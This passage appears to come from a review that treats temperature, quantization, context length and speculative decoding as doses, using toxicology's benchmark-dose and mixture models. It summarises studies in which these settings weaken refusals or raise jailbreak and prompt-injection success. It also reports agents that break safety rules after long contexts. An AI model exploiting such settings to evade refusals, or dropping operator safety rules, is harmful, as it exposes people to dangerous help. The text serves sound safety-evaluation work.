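Erik Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* found something similar in real models. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 replies. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose five replies did not all get the same label.

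| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

Full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1.0, at 3.0% of replies. Larsen suggests that sampling at high temperatures may produce text too incoherent to be useful. The cancelling in the two-prompt example could also contribute to the low rate.

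More than half of the rise in flips comes between temperatures of 0 and 0.3, even though the curve for a gap of 4 is practically flat in that range. Prompts with very small gaps would explain this, because with a gap of 0.5, the probability of compliance is already 16% at a temperature of 0.3. So even a low temperature creates a substantial risk that a model will comply with requests it barely refuses.

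The headline numbers overstate the danger, though, partly because many flips are between refusal and partial help. Across all twenty replies to each prompt, 24.9% of prompts had at least one flip, but only 11.4% did once Larsen counted partial help as refusal. Instability also varies a lot by type of request, and it is much less worrying for song lyrics than for nerve agents. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable (fewer than 16 of 20 replies shared a label), compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm.

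Some flips at temperature zero come from the test itself. Llama gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 to only 17.6%. Replies probably varied because graphics cards don't always add numbers in the same order. The judge ran at a temperature of 1.0 and sometimes labeled identical texts differently, as it did for 9 of the 154 Qwen prompts with five identical replies.

Larsen also measured how often a single reply gets the same label as the majority of five. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement fell from 98.7% at temperature zero to 90.3% at 1.0. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because the single reply is one of the five. Agreement with the majority is also the wrong measure when one compliant reply is enough to do harm. Among the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced any compliant reply, the median number of tries needed to get one was 2. These are only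 13% of all combinations, and they include requests that the models usually fulfil.

### Does the rate of harm rise with temperature?

In most of the other tests, the failure rate rises a little with temperature. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, drew 100 replies to each prompt from a small Gemma model. The failure rate was 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The extra risk at 1.0 is therefore about 2.2%, far below the usual 10% benchmark response, but a straight line between the points crosses 1% at a temperature of about 0.5.

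Testing many prompts once each gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, so Broadwater's claim that testing each prompt only once or a few times underestimates the probability of failure is wrong for that average. Such tests do undercount the prompts that fail occasionally, and Broadwater found that estimates for most individual prompts settled only after 20 to 50 replies.

The size and direction of temperature's effect vary between models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and found more harmful replies at 0.7 in every Llama-based model but no clear effect in Mistral-based ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that attack success on a set of jailbreak prompts rose steeply at temperatures above 0.8 in two safety-trained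 reasoning models. Chen and colleagues give an example in the opposite direction, in which a Llama-2 model refused a request at 0.9 but answered it at 0.7. This is weak evidence, because two replies at the same temperature could differ in the same way.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four automated jailbreak attacks on five models. Raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 sometimes increased attack success and sometimes reduced it, by at most 18 percentage points. They conclude that testers needn't report this temperature. That goes too far, because one passage gives the evaluation set as only ten prompts, and with so few prompts an 18-point change could easily be chance. Successful attacks are also a special case, because once an attack has made a model comply most of the time, extra randomness mostly gives it chances to refuse.

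Monteuuis and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict in all k tries. Raising k from one to ten lowered attack success by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature zero, so it came from the judge's randomness rather than the target model's. At k = 10, one attack's success rate was 86% with the judge at temperature zero and 32% at 1.0. The simplest fix is to run the judge at temperature zero.

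Their rule is also poorly suited to setting a safety limit, because it requires all k attempts to succeed, and someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k succeed with probability p^k. At p = 90%, all ten of ten attempts succeed about 35% of the time, while at least one success is practically certain.

### How toxicologists treat mixtures

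An operator who compresses a model may also run it at a high temperature, so testing each setting separately may not be enough. Toxicologists face the same problem when people are exposed to several chemicals at once. They start with one of two rules for predicting the mixture's effect, both of which assume that the chemicals don't change how each other act.

Dose addition is for chemicals that act in the same way, so that one is in effect a dilution of the other. Each dose counts as a fraction of the dose that would cause the chosen effect alone. The mixture should cause that effect when

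d1 / BMD1 + d2 / BMD2 = 1

Independent action is for chemicals that act in different ways. A subject escapes harm only by escaping both, so if P1 and P2 are the extra risks from each chemical alone, the extra risk from the mixture is

1 − (1 − P1)(1 − P2)

A mixture shows synergy if it does more harm than the rule predicts, and antagonism if it does less, so the same result can be classified differently under different rules. Suppose two chemicals both follow a Weibull curve with k = 3, and someone takes half of each chemical's benchmark dose, the dose that gives 10% extra risk. Each half dose alone gives an extra risk of 1.3%. Independent action predicts 2.6% for the two together, and dose addition predicts 10%. A measured extra risk of 6% would therefore be synergy under independent action and antagonism under dose addition.

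### Temperature and precision together

Prasad and Pal have run the largest test of temperature and precision together. They tested nine models from six families at every combination of three precisions (16 bits, 8 bits with GPTQ and 4 bits with AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A panel of six judge models labelled about 2,000 replies per configuration.

Lowering precision alone did little harm in most models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest defences to begin with. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0% at 4 bits, an extra risk of 21.5%. Kadadekar's audit found far more damage from AWQ, so the result for the other models may not hold for smaller models or different judges.

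Temperature mainly affected consistency. In vulnerable models, the decision flip rate reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1.0, even where average attack success changed only modestly. This is more than twice Larsen's highest figure, but flip rates from different studies are hard to compare because they rise with the number of replies per prompt. A prompt with a 5% chance of compliance shows a flip in 23% of tests with five replies and in 64% of tests with twenty.

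To measure the joint effect, Prasad and Pal use what they call a Compound Degradation Index. Its values run from −0.195 to +0.045, and they describe them as "largely sub-additive", meaning that the combination usually did less harm than the two separate effects added together. The standard way to measure a departure from a sum is

I = A(q,T) − A(q,0) − A(0,T) + A(0,0)

where A is the attack success rate, q is the reduced precision and the zeros stand for the original precision and temperature zero. If their index takes this form, −0.195 means that the combination's attack success rate was 19.5 percentage points lower than a simple sum would predict.

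A plain sum differs from both of the toxicologists' rules. Independent action is slightly sub-additive, because one setting can't unlock a request that the other has already unlocked. It predicts an index of −(1 − A(0,0)) × P1 × P2. For SmolLM3-3B, with an extra risk of 21.5% from rounding and, say, 10% from temperature, that would be only −0.018. To reach −0.195, each setting would need an extra risk of about 44%, even with no background harm. The most negative values would therefore be real antagonism, while those just below zero could be independent action.

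Dose addition is harder to apply here than independent action because it requires a benchmark dose for each setting, and a setting that doesn't raise attack success has none. Independent action requires only the measured effects.

The two-token model suggests why the index could have either sign. Suppose rounding adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the gap between refusal and compliance. The table shows the resulting compliance rates for a firm refusal and a narrow one.

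| Gap | Temperature 1 alone | Rounding alone | Independent action predicts | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 30.9% | 49.5% | 35.2% |

The two settings are synergistic for the firm refusal, because rounding sometimes shrinks the gap and raising the temperature then has a larger effect. They are antagonistic for the narrow refusal, because both act on a decision that was already close to even. A list containing both kinds of prompt could have an index near zero even if the combined settings weakened its firmest refusals more than the separate tests predict. Prasad and Pal's results fit this account but don't test it, since an overall rate can't show which prompts were firmly refused. Unlike random noise, real rounding errors also tend to push a given model in one direction, as Kaya found.

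Other evidence suggests that rounding, like temperature, mainly affects close decisions. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examined how models choose between fixed answers, not whether they refuse. For one model, questions where the top answer had less than 70% probability before rounding made up 16.3% of the test but 86% to 100% of the answers that rounding changed.

Temperature can also worsen the effect of settings other than precision. Some models pass text through the same layers several times, and an operator can save computing power by reducing the number of passes. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) cut one such model to a single pass and measured how much of its refusal behaviour remained. The score was 0.133 at temperature zero but averaged 0.029 over three runs at 0.7. Temperature alone might account for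 some of that loss, so showing synergy would require the same temperature comparison with all the passes in place.

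## What happens as the context grows longer?

A longer context changes what the model reads, which rounding and temperature do not. As the context grows, the operator's instructions make up a smaller part of it. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes robot runs of hundreds of steps, in which every tool call adds text and every observation adds an image. By the time the robot's arm nears an obstacle, tens of thousands of tokens follow the safety instruction.

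A token count doesn't separate inert filler, which can only dilute everything else, from active content, such as a user's repeated demands or the model's own earlier concessions. Toxicologists make a similar distinction when they test a chemical on rats. They often mix the chemical into corn oil, and they give the control group the oil alone so that they don't blame the chemical for an effect of the oil.

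Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, separated the effect of dilution from the effect of length on detection by 15 safety classifiers, models that screen text for harm. When they surrounded a harmful passage with harmless encyclopaedia text, the average detection rate fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768. When they filled the space with copies of the harmful passage instead, the rate fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution. Chat models may behave differently, but testers often use such classifiers as judges, and a judge that reads the whole context may miss more harm as the context grows.

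### Agents with padded prompts

The most direct test of length is *When Refusals Fail*. Its 44 tasks come from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools to carry out harmful jobs, such as fraud, or harmless ones. The prompts listed every step and named the first tool, so that poor planning would not limit the results. The study then added one of four kinds of padding:

- random tokens,
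- fiction unrelated to the task,
- articles and textbook passages related to the task's category, or
- descriptions of other tasks, which the agent was told to ignore.

The padding came before or after the task description. It ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens where the model supported that many, with one test at 800,000. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Advertised limit (tokens) | Success on harmless tasks | Refusal of harmful tasks |
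|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | 80% → 40% at 200,000 | About 5% → 40% at 200,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Falls to zero at 200,000 | About 80% → 10% at 200,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Falls by 10 points | Dips, then jumps near the limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable to 10,000, not tested further | Stays very high |

According to the paper's abstract, performance in models with limits of one or two million tokens had already fallen by more than 50% at 100,000 tokens. This fits Grok 4 Fast, whose performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, but GPT-4.1-nano declined more gradually. The 10% figure for Grok's refusals also comes from the abstract, but in the body of the paper they are said to have fallen by half, which would leave about 40%. Refusals fell in both accounts, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

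The same number of added tokens could have very different effects depending on their content and position. In GPT-4.1-nano, fiction lowered the score on harmful tasks least and descriptions of other tasks lowered it most. Random padding also lowered the score more when it came after the task description than before it, perhaps because it separated the instructions from the work. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found a similar dependence on content in a test of ability. At 64,000 tokens, moving the relevant material from the end of the context to the middle lowered five models' scores by 22 to 94 points with one kind of filler, but three of those models' scores changed by no more than 4 points with neutral filler. Neutral filler may also have little effect on refusal, since 512 to 8,192 tokens of filler did not systematically worsen the collapse in *Alignment Collapse*.

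### Refusing more or working worse

An agent can do less harm because it refuses more often or because it has become too incompetent to finish the job. Roughly,

harm score = (1 − refusal rate) × score on the tasks it does not refuse

GPT-4.1-nano's harm score fell about threefold at 200,000 tokens. The rise in refusals from 5% to 40% would by itself leave 60/95, or 63%, of the original score. The model's success on harmless tasks also halved. Together, the two changes would leave about 32% of the score, close to the third that remained. On this estimate, the loss of competence reduced the harm score slightly more than the additional refusals did. The estimate is rough because the figures are rounded and a run that ends in refusal can still earn credit for earlier steps.

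Even the additional refusals may not reflect caution. *When Refusals Fail* suggests that something other than safety training could have triggered them. A confused agent may say that it can't continue, and a judge may label that a refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by counting refusals that cite harm separately from those that cite a missing ability or tool.

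The distinction matters when setting a benchmark dose for Grok 4 Fast. For its willingness to attempt harmful tasks, an extra risk of 10% means a fall in refusals from 80% to 72%. Its refusals fell below 72% well before 200,000 tokens on either of the paper's figures. But an agent that can't complete anything has a harm score of zero, so a curve fitted to that score would make 200,000 tokens look like the safest setting. That apparent safety would disappear once a new version of the model could handle a long context.

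Combining the two causes can also produce a curve that turns. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Added tokens | Refusal rate | Success when not refusing | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 85% | 34% |
| 50,000 | 40% | 70% | 42% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 30% | 24% |
| 200,000 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

An extra risk of 10% corresponds to a harm score of 26.2%. The curve rises above that level before 10,000 tokens and drops back below it before 100,000, where the agent refuses only one harmful task in five. EFSA's curves can't fit the last column, but they could fit each of the other two if those columns counted non-refusals instead of refusals and failures instead of successes. A tester could therefore model and report refusal and competence separately, using success on harmless tasks to check competence.

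Some studies report harm separately from refusals. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives the refusal rate, the overall harm score and the harm score among runs without a refusal. Refusal rates alone can mislead even when the context length is fixed. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of direct harmful requests and fulfilled 2.7%. Inside an agent program for drug research, it refused only 8.7% but still fulfilled only 1.3%.

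### Current models and longer contexts

Most current models still refuse an openly harmful request in a long context. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 AdvBench requests, placed word for word in contexts of different lengths. The average share of safe replies was 100% with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Two Claude models and GPT-5.2 stayed at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% and then 55%, and its drop accounts for more than half of the average loss at 64,000 tokens. The study counts an attack as successful only if the reply gets the top score on a five-point scale, so partial help probably counts as safe.

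A model is more likely to stop following an instruction given early in a conversation. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 103 ordinary tasks, each with a safety rule, such as backing up a file before deleting it. The agents had to resume the task either right away or after about 6,000 tokens of harmless chat, and the user either repeated the rule or didn't. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task but broke the rule.

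| Model | Short, repeated | Short, not repeated | Long, repeated | Long, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

For GPT-5.5, neither the chat nor the missing reminder had any effect alone, so independent action would predict a rate of 1.0% for the two together. The actual rate was 12.4%, which shows clear synergy. Repeating the rule in one sentence removed the effect without shortening the context. The experiment tested only one long context length, so it can't show the shape of the dose-response curve.

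Shen and colleagues also sort every run into one of five outcomes: safe completion, unsafe completion, safe non-completion, an unsafe attempt that doesn't finish, and a failure to make progress. These categories separate caution from incompetence better than a refusal rate does. In the hardest condition, Llama-3.1-8B failed to make progress in 50.1% of runs and broke the rule while completing the task in another 25.0%, so incompetence does not reliably prevent accidents.

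*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) comes close to calculating a benchmark dose for conversation length. Gamage gave 12 models formatting rules during a simulated debugging session and checked whether the models still followed them at turns 5 to 25. Gamage defines "Safe Turn Depth" as the turn at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%. For a ban on bullet points, this was 10.6 turns for Mistral Large 3 (interval 5.0 to 16.7) and 7.1 turns for Qwen 3.5.

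This is closer to a median effective dose, the dose at which half the subjects respond, than to a benchmark dose. With no added tool descriptions, Mistral complied in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 53% at turn 10. With turn 5 as the background, a straight line between those points reaches 10% extra risk at about turn 7. Qwen's published figure of 7.1 is also doubtful. The definition uses the trials with added tool descriptions, in which Qwen complied only 10% of the time at turn 5 and never reached 50%, but 7.1 matches the trials without them. Breaking a rule about bullet points harms nobody, so rules about passwords or file deletion may follow a different curve.

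The study's best contribution is a control that separates the effect of the added text's content from the effect of its length. In tests of two models, Gamage replaced the added descriptions of cloud tools with neutral ones of similar length. The content of the original descriptions accounted for 62% of their effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and all of it in Llama 3.3 70B.

### Longer conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that in long exchanges with ChatGPT "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Salmani and Lewis tested this with three open models in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026). A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful aim. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at first to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the fifty-first.

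All of the study's thousands of conversations began with one of two harmful prompts, so the results provide little evidence about other requests. Salmani and Lewis also point out that they did not isolate length as the cause, because persistence, earlier concessions and the number of tokens all increased together. A fair control would place a single harmful request after the same number of harmless turns.

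*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) reports how eight models each answered 500 fixed three-turn conversations in which a user with a serious illness planned to treat it without a doctor. The rate of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. Turn number is a poor measure of dose here because the question changed along with the length of the context. The fall may only mean that the last question was easier to handle safely.

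The reversal disappears if the measure is the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply so far. This share can't fall, and it rose from 26.4% to about 66% and then 71.6%. The measure suits advice that a user can act on immediately, because a later refusal doesn't take the advice back. But it would also rise if every turn carried the same small risk, so it can't show whether the model is getting worse.

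### Fitting a curve to context length

Context lengths range from a few hundred tokens to a million, so testers usually space them by ratios. This spacing also suits a simplified case in which a model spreads its attention evenly. A 50-token safety rule would then get 5% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.05% in one of 100,000, and each tenfold increase in length would cut its share tenfold. Real models don't spread attention evenly, and Shen and colleagues note that a longer context need not reduce attention to a particular rule. Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that harmful compliance can grow as a power law in the number of examples in a prompt, which is another reason to space lengths by ratios.

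The difficulty is that the control has no added tokens, and zero has no logarithm. Adding a constant before taking the logarithm avoids this, but the choice of constant can change the answer. For Gemini 3 Flash in the tests by Fu and colleagues, extra risk rose from zero to 28% at 16,000 tokens. A straight line between those points reaches 10% at these lengths:

| Dose scale, for L added tokens | Length at 10% extra risk |
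|---|---|
| L | 5,700 tokens |
| ln(1 + L/1,000) | 1,750 tokens |
| ln(1 + L/100) | 510 tokens |

The Weibull curve needs no added constant. With no background risk and k at 0.43, it passes exactly through the results at 16,000 and 64,000 tokens and gives a benchmark dose of about 1,150 tokens. Fixing k at 1 raises the benchmark dose to about 8,900 tokens, but the curve then fits the data badly. The lower estimate is less than a tenth of the shortest tested length, which is one of EFSA's warning signs. Tests at 1,000 and 4,000 tokens would improve the estimate far more than one test at a million.

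Fewer tokens don't always mean a smaller dose, either. Some operators compress a long context into a short numerical summary to save computing power. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) reports that this compression cut one Mistral model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 62.8% to 10.9%.

A trend can also reverse beyond the tested range. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose as the context grew to 200,000 tokens but had fallen again at 800,000, while its performance kept getting worse. A study that stopped at 200,000 would have found a steadily rising curve. A benchmark dose from such data applies only to the range in which the tester has checked the direction of the effect.

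An average across models is almost meaningless when they change in opposite directions. If Grok 4 Fast's refusals fell by half, the mean refusal rate of Grok and GPT-4.1-nano would go from 42.5% to 40%, even though each model's rate would change by at least 35 points. Conversation length can also affect models in opposite ways. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that attacks over several turns succeeded more often than single prompts against GPT-5.4 (24.7% vs. 2.7%) but less often against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite (7.9% vs. 34.1%).

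As with rounding, each model needs its own benchmark dose, and some will have none within the tested range. For a group of models, the share that exceeds the benchmark response is more informative than the average. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, 2 of the 15 models exceeded 10% extra risk at 16,000 tokens, but only 1 did at 64,000. The count fell because Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 89% safe replies to 91%, and with 100 requests per model, a change that small could easily be due to chance.

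## Does the depth of speculative decoding affect safety?

In theory it does not, provided the main model checks the draft in the standard way. Unlike the other three settings, standard speculative decoding changes neither the main model's probabilities nor the text it reads. At a depth of N, one round works as follows:

1. The draft model writes N tokens, one after another.
2. The main model reads all N tokens in a single pass and calculates its own probabilities at each position, including the position after the last one.
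3. Going from left to right, the software accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the main model's probability for that token and q is the draft model's.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the corrected remainder. This is the amount by which p exceeds q for each token, rescaled to add up to 1.
5. If it accepts all N tokens, it picks one bonus token from the main model's probabilities.

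A round therefore adds between 1 and N + 1 tokens to the reply.

### Why exact speculation should give a flat curve

Suppose a reply can open with only two tokens, and the draft model is much more willing to comply than the main model.

| | "I" (refusal) | "The" (compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, p | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Draft model, q | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance of acceptance, min(1, p/q) | 1 | 1/6 |
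| Drafted and accepted | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Picked after a rejection | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The software rejects five-sixths of the drafts that open with "The", or half of all drafts. Only "I" has a higher probability in the main model than in the draft model, so every replacement is "I". The totals match the main model's probabilities exactly. The same holds for any vocabulary, because accepted drafts contribute the smaller of p and q, replacements contribute any amount by which p exceeds q, and the two add up to p.

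Depth does not appear in this calculation, so it should affect only speed. When the software accepts half of the drafted tokens at every position, as it does here, a round adds an average of 1.5 tokens at depth 1, 1.97 at depth 5 and 2.00 at depth 12.

At temperature zero, the main model's top token has all the probability, so the software accepts a drafted token only if it is that token. The reply should then be identical to one written without a draft. Speculative decoding therefore preserves the main model's behavior, including any loss of refusals caused by rounding.

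According to vLLM's documentation page *Speculative Decoding*, the method is lossless only up to the precision of the hardware, and number formats and batch size (how many requests the machine handles together) can change the output.

### Kadadekar's tests at temperature zero

Kadadekar compared replies with and without a draft model on 953 prompts, 468 on safety and the rest on general knowledge. The main models, two from Qwen and one Llama, had 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. With exact speculation, 90.7% of the 2,859 pairs of replies matched byte for byte. Only 10 of the 267 mismatches changed the safety label.

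In the hardest test, Kadadekar used a hostile draft model. This was a small Llama model retrained on pairs of better and worse replies with the labels swapped, so that it learned to prefer the harmful ones. On its own, it refused 2% of harmful requests, down from 93% before retraining. The unchanged main model gave the same 4,006 replies with this draft model as with the ordinary one, including replies to 420 prompts at each of the five depths (1, 3, 5, 8 and 12). This result is expected from the algorithm, so the test mainly shows that the software has no bug or shortcut that lets the draft model change the replies.

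The study's headline figure is a largest effect size of 0.024, on a scale called Cohen's h:

h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and statisticians usually treat effects below 0.2 as trivial. The 0.024 corresponds to a fall in refusals from 79% to 78% on AdvBench alone, and it came from switching between two 16-bit number formats. In the main comparisons of speculation with no speculation, the AdvBench effect was zero for every pair of models. The format switch left only 36% to 53% of replies identical, and it had a larger effect, 0.054, on one model's jailbreak results.

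The flat slope in the 70-billion-parameter run is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kadadekar never ran that model without a draft. The safety rate varied by no more than 0.36 percentage points across the five depths, so depth 12 seems no worse than depth 1. But a dose-response curve needs a measurement at zero dose, which here means no draft. If using any draft lowered safety, and more depth lowered it no further, the measured curve would be just as flat.

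### Testing whether two rates are equivalent

An ordinary significance test assumes that two rates are equal unless there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. A small study often provides too little evidence, which is the NOAEL's main defect. An equivalence test instead assumes that the rates differ by at least a stated margin. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, the rates count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely inside the margin. Small studies tend to fail this test, so a developer who wants to claim safety has a reason to collect more data.

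Kadadekar set the margin at 3 points and reports that 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The other two were general-knowledge comparisons in which both rates were 100%, where the usual formula doesn't work. But the study reports minimum detectable effects of 7.4 to 8.3 points, depending on the pair of models, so an ordinary test could easily miss a real change of 5 points. Data that imprecise normally cannot show that a difference is smaller than 3 points.

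Some of the reported passes also do not fit the published counts. One example lists 100 AdvBench prompts per condition, with 79% refusals in both. If the two sets of replies are independent samples, the 90% interval is about ±9.5 points, and narrowing it to ±3 would take about 1,000 prompts per condition. In the comparison of number formats, a change of +2.7 points on jailbreak prompts also counts as a pass. Even with the most favourable pairing possible, a pass at that difference would require about 7,900 prompts, and the run had only 4,006 replies per pair of models. Some passes therefore seem to mean only that the observed difference was below 3 points.

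The paired labels are stronger evidence than the equivalence tests. Minimum detectable effects of 7 or 8 points are roughly right for independent samples, but here the same prompts nearly always got the same label. Even if all 10 changed labels had been on safety prompts and in the harmful direction, the upper 95% limit on the shift would be only about 1.2 points across the three pairs of models. That supports a 3-point margin for the safety prompts as a whole, but not for each benchmark separately, because the exact paired test would find a significant difference on AdvBench only if at least 6 of its 100 prompts changed in the same direction.

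A margin of 3 percentage points may also be too wide. For the Qwen model that gives 3% unsafe replies, it would allow that rate to double.

The results are also limited to temperature zero, one serving program (vLLM) and two model families. Kadadekar did not test tree-based variants, in which the draft branches into several possible continuations. Depth is also not always fixed. vLLM (2026) describes an adaptive method that uses confidence to set how much of a draft to verify.

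### Looser acceptance as the dose

Operators who want more speed can make the software accept tokens that the standard rule would reject. Engineers call this lossy speculation because the output no longer follows the main model's probabilities. In this case, the looseness of the rule is a more natural dose than depth.

*Revisiting Lossy Verification* gives formulas for several such rules, which differ in how they treat a token that the draft favours much more than the main model does. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows that one family of rules amounts to mixing the two models. If w is the draft's share of the mixture, the software accepts a token with probability

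min(1, ((1 − w)·p + w·q) / q)

and the output follows (1 − w)·p + w·q. This dose has a true zero, where speculation is exact, and a maximum of 1, where the draft model writes everything. In the two-token example, the probability of compliance is 0.1 + 0.5w, so the extra risk is 0.5w / 0.9. The benchmark dose is w = 0.18 for 10% extra risk and 0.018 for 1%. At w = 0.18, the share of accepted tokens rises only from 50% to 59%.

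Another rule, called lenience, accepts a token with probability min(1, p/(ℓ·q)), where p and q are the probabilities that the main and draft models give the token, and ℓ is 1 for exact speculation and smaller for looser acceptance. If the draft model overrates a token, lenience raises its probability to at most p/ℓ. Suppose a compliant answer would begin with "The", which the main model gives a probability of 0.1% and the draft model gives 60%. Mixing in 20% of the draft raises the probability of compliance to about 12%, while lenience with ℓ = 0.5 caps it at 0.2%. A limit on looseness would therefore have to specify the rule as well as the number.

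On a coding test in the same study, a version without such a cap solved 50% of problems at its loosest setting, while a version with the cap solved 76%. The study did not test refusals.

### What loose acceptance does to safety

In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured safety under six loose rules at temperature zero and depth 5, varying the looseness of each. They used 200 prompts containing jailbreaks and 200 containing prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the input to make a model abandon its task. The paper reports how much of the gap between the draft and the main model each rule retains. The table shows those scores converted into attack success rates, averaged over the six rules and all their settings.

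| Test and main model | Main model alone | Exact speculation | Loose speculation | Draft alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 9.2% | 25.8% | 80.5% |
| Jailbreaks, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 15.9% | 34.3% | 89.5% |
| Injections, Qwen3-8B | 18.0% | 24.7% | 41.7% | 97.0% |
| Injections, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 18.3% | 35.9% | 94.0% |

Loose acceptance clearly made the models less safe. Compared with exact speculation, the extra risk on jailbreaks was about 18% for Qwen and 22% for Llama. Results also varied greatly between acceptance rules, with Qwen's average jailbreak success rate at 11% under one rule and 41% under another.

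The rise from 8.5% to 15.9% for Llama is unexpected, because exact speculation at temperature zero should reproduce the main model's replies. Zhang and colleagues generated 32 replies at a time, so batch effects could have contributed, as could a bug or inconsistent labels from the judge model. Whatever the cause, the fair control for a loose rule is exact speculation on the same software, because comparing the loose rule with the main model alone would attribute the whole difference to looseness.

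Resistance to attacks often began to fall once the software accepted about 30% of drafted tokens, while under several acceptance rules, maths and coding scores held until about 70%. An operator who checked only those scores could therefore choose an unsafe setting. The acceptance rate is a poor dose for a benchmark-dose calculation because it is above zero even when speculation is exact, and it depends on how predictable the text is. A better dose would be the setting that controls the acceptance rule, or the resulting distance from the main model's probabilities.

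Zhang and colleagues also found that the first few accepted tokens had the largest effect on safety, which fits the importance of "I" in refusals. Applying the exact rule to only the first token lowered Qwen's average jailbreak success rate by about 19 points. Llama's rate fell by only 3 points with one exact token but by 26 with four, and average speed barely changed. Two systems that accept tokens equally loosely after the opening can therefore have very different risks.

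Depth may affect safety slightly when acceptance is loose, because under many rules the bonus token comes from the main model alone. If the software accepts every draft, bonus tokens make up half of the reply at depth 1 but only one-thirteenth at depth 12. However, the first token is always drafted, so changing the depth gives no extra protection at the start of the reply, where refusals are most fragile. Zhang and colleagues varied the depth from 3 to 8 and found that their repair helped about the same amount at every depth, but they don't report the attack success rate at each one.

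### How common is loose acceptance?

Serving systems differ in whether they offer loose acceptance rules. Modular lists typical acceptance, which accepts any drafted token to which the main model assigns a high enough probability, as an ordinary option. Zhang and colleagues say that vLLM supports loose acceptance, but Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, found no such rule and had to modify the program.

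This disagreement affects Kadadekar's study, which also reports no harm from typical acceptance. Kadadekar selected this method through vLLM's "probabilistic" option, but vLLM does not list typical acceptance among its choices. That part of the study may have tested exact speculation and labeled it typical acceptance.

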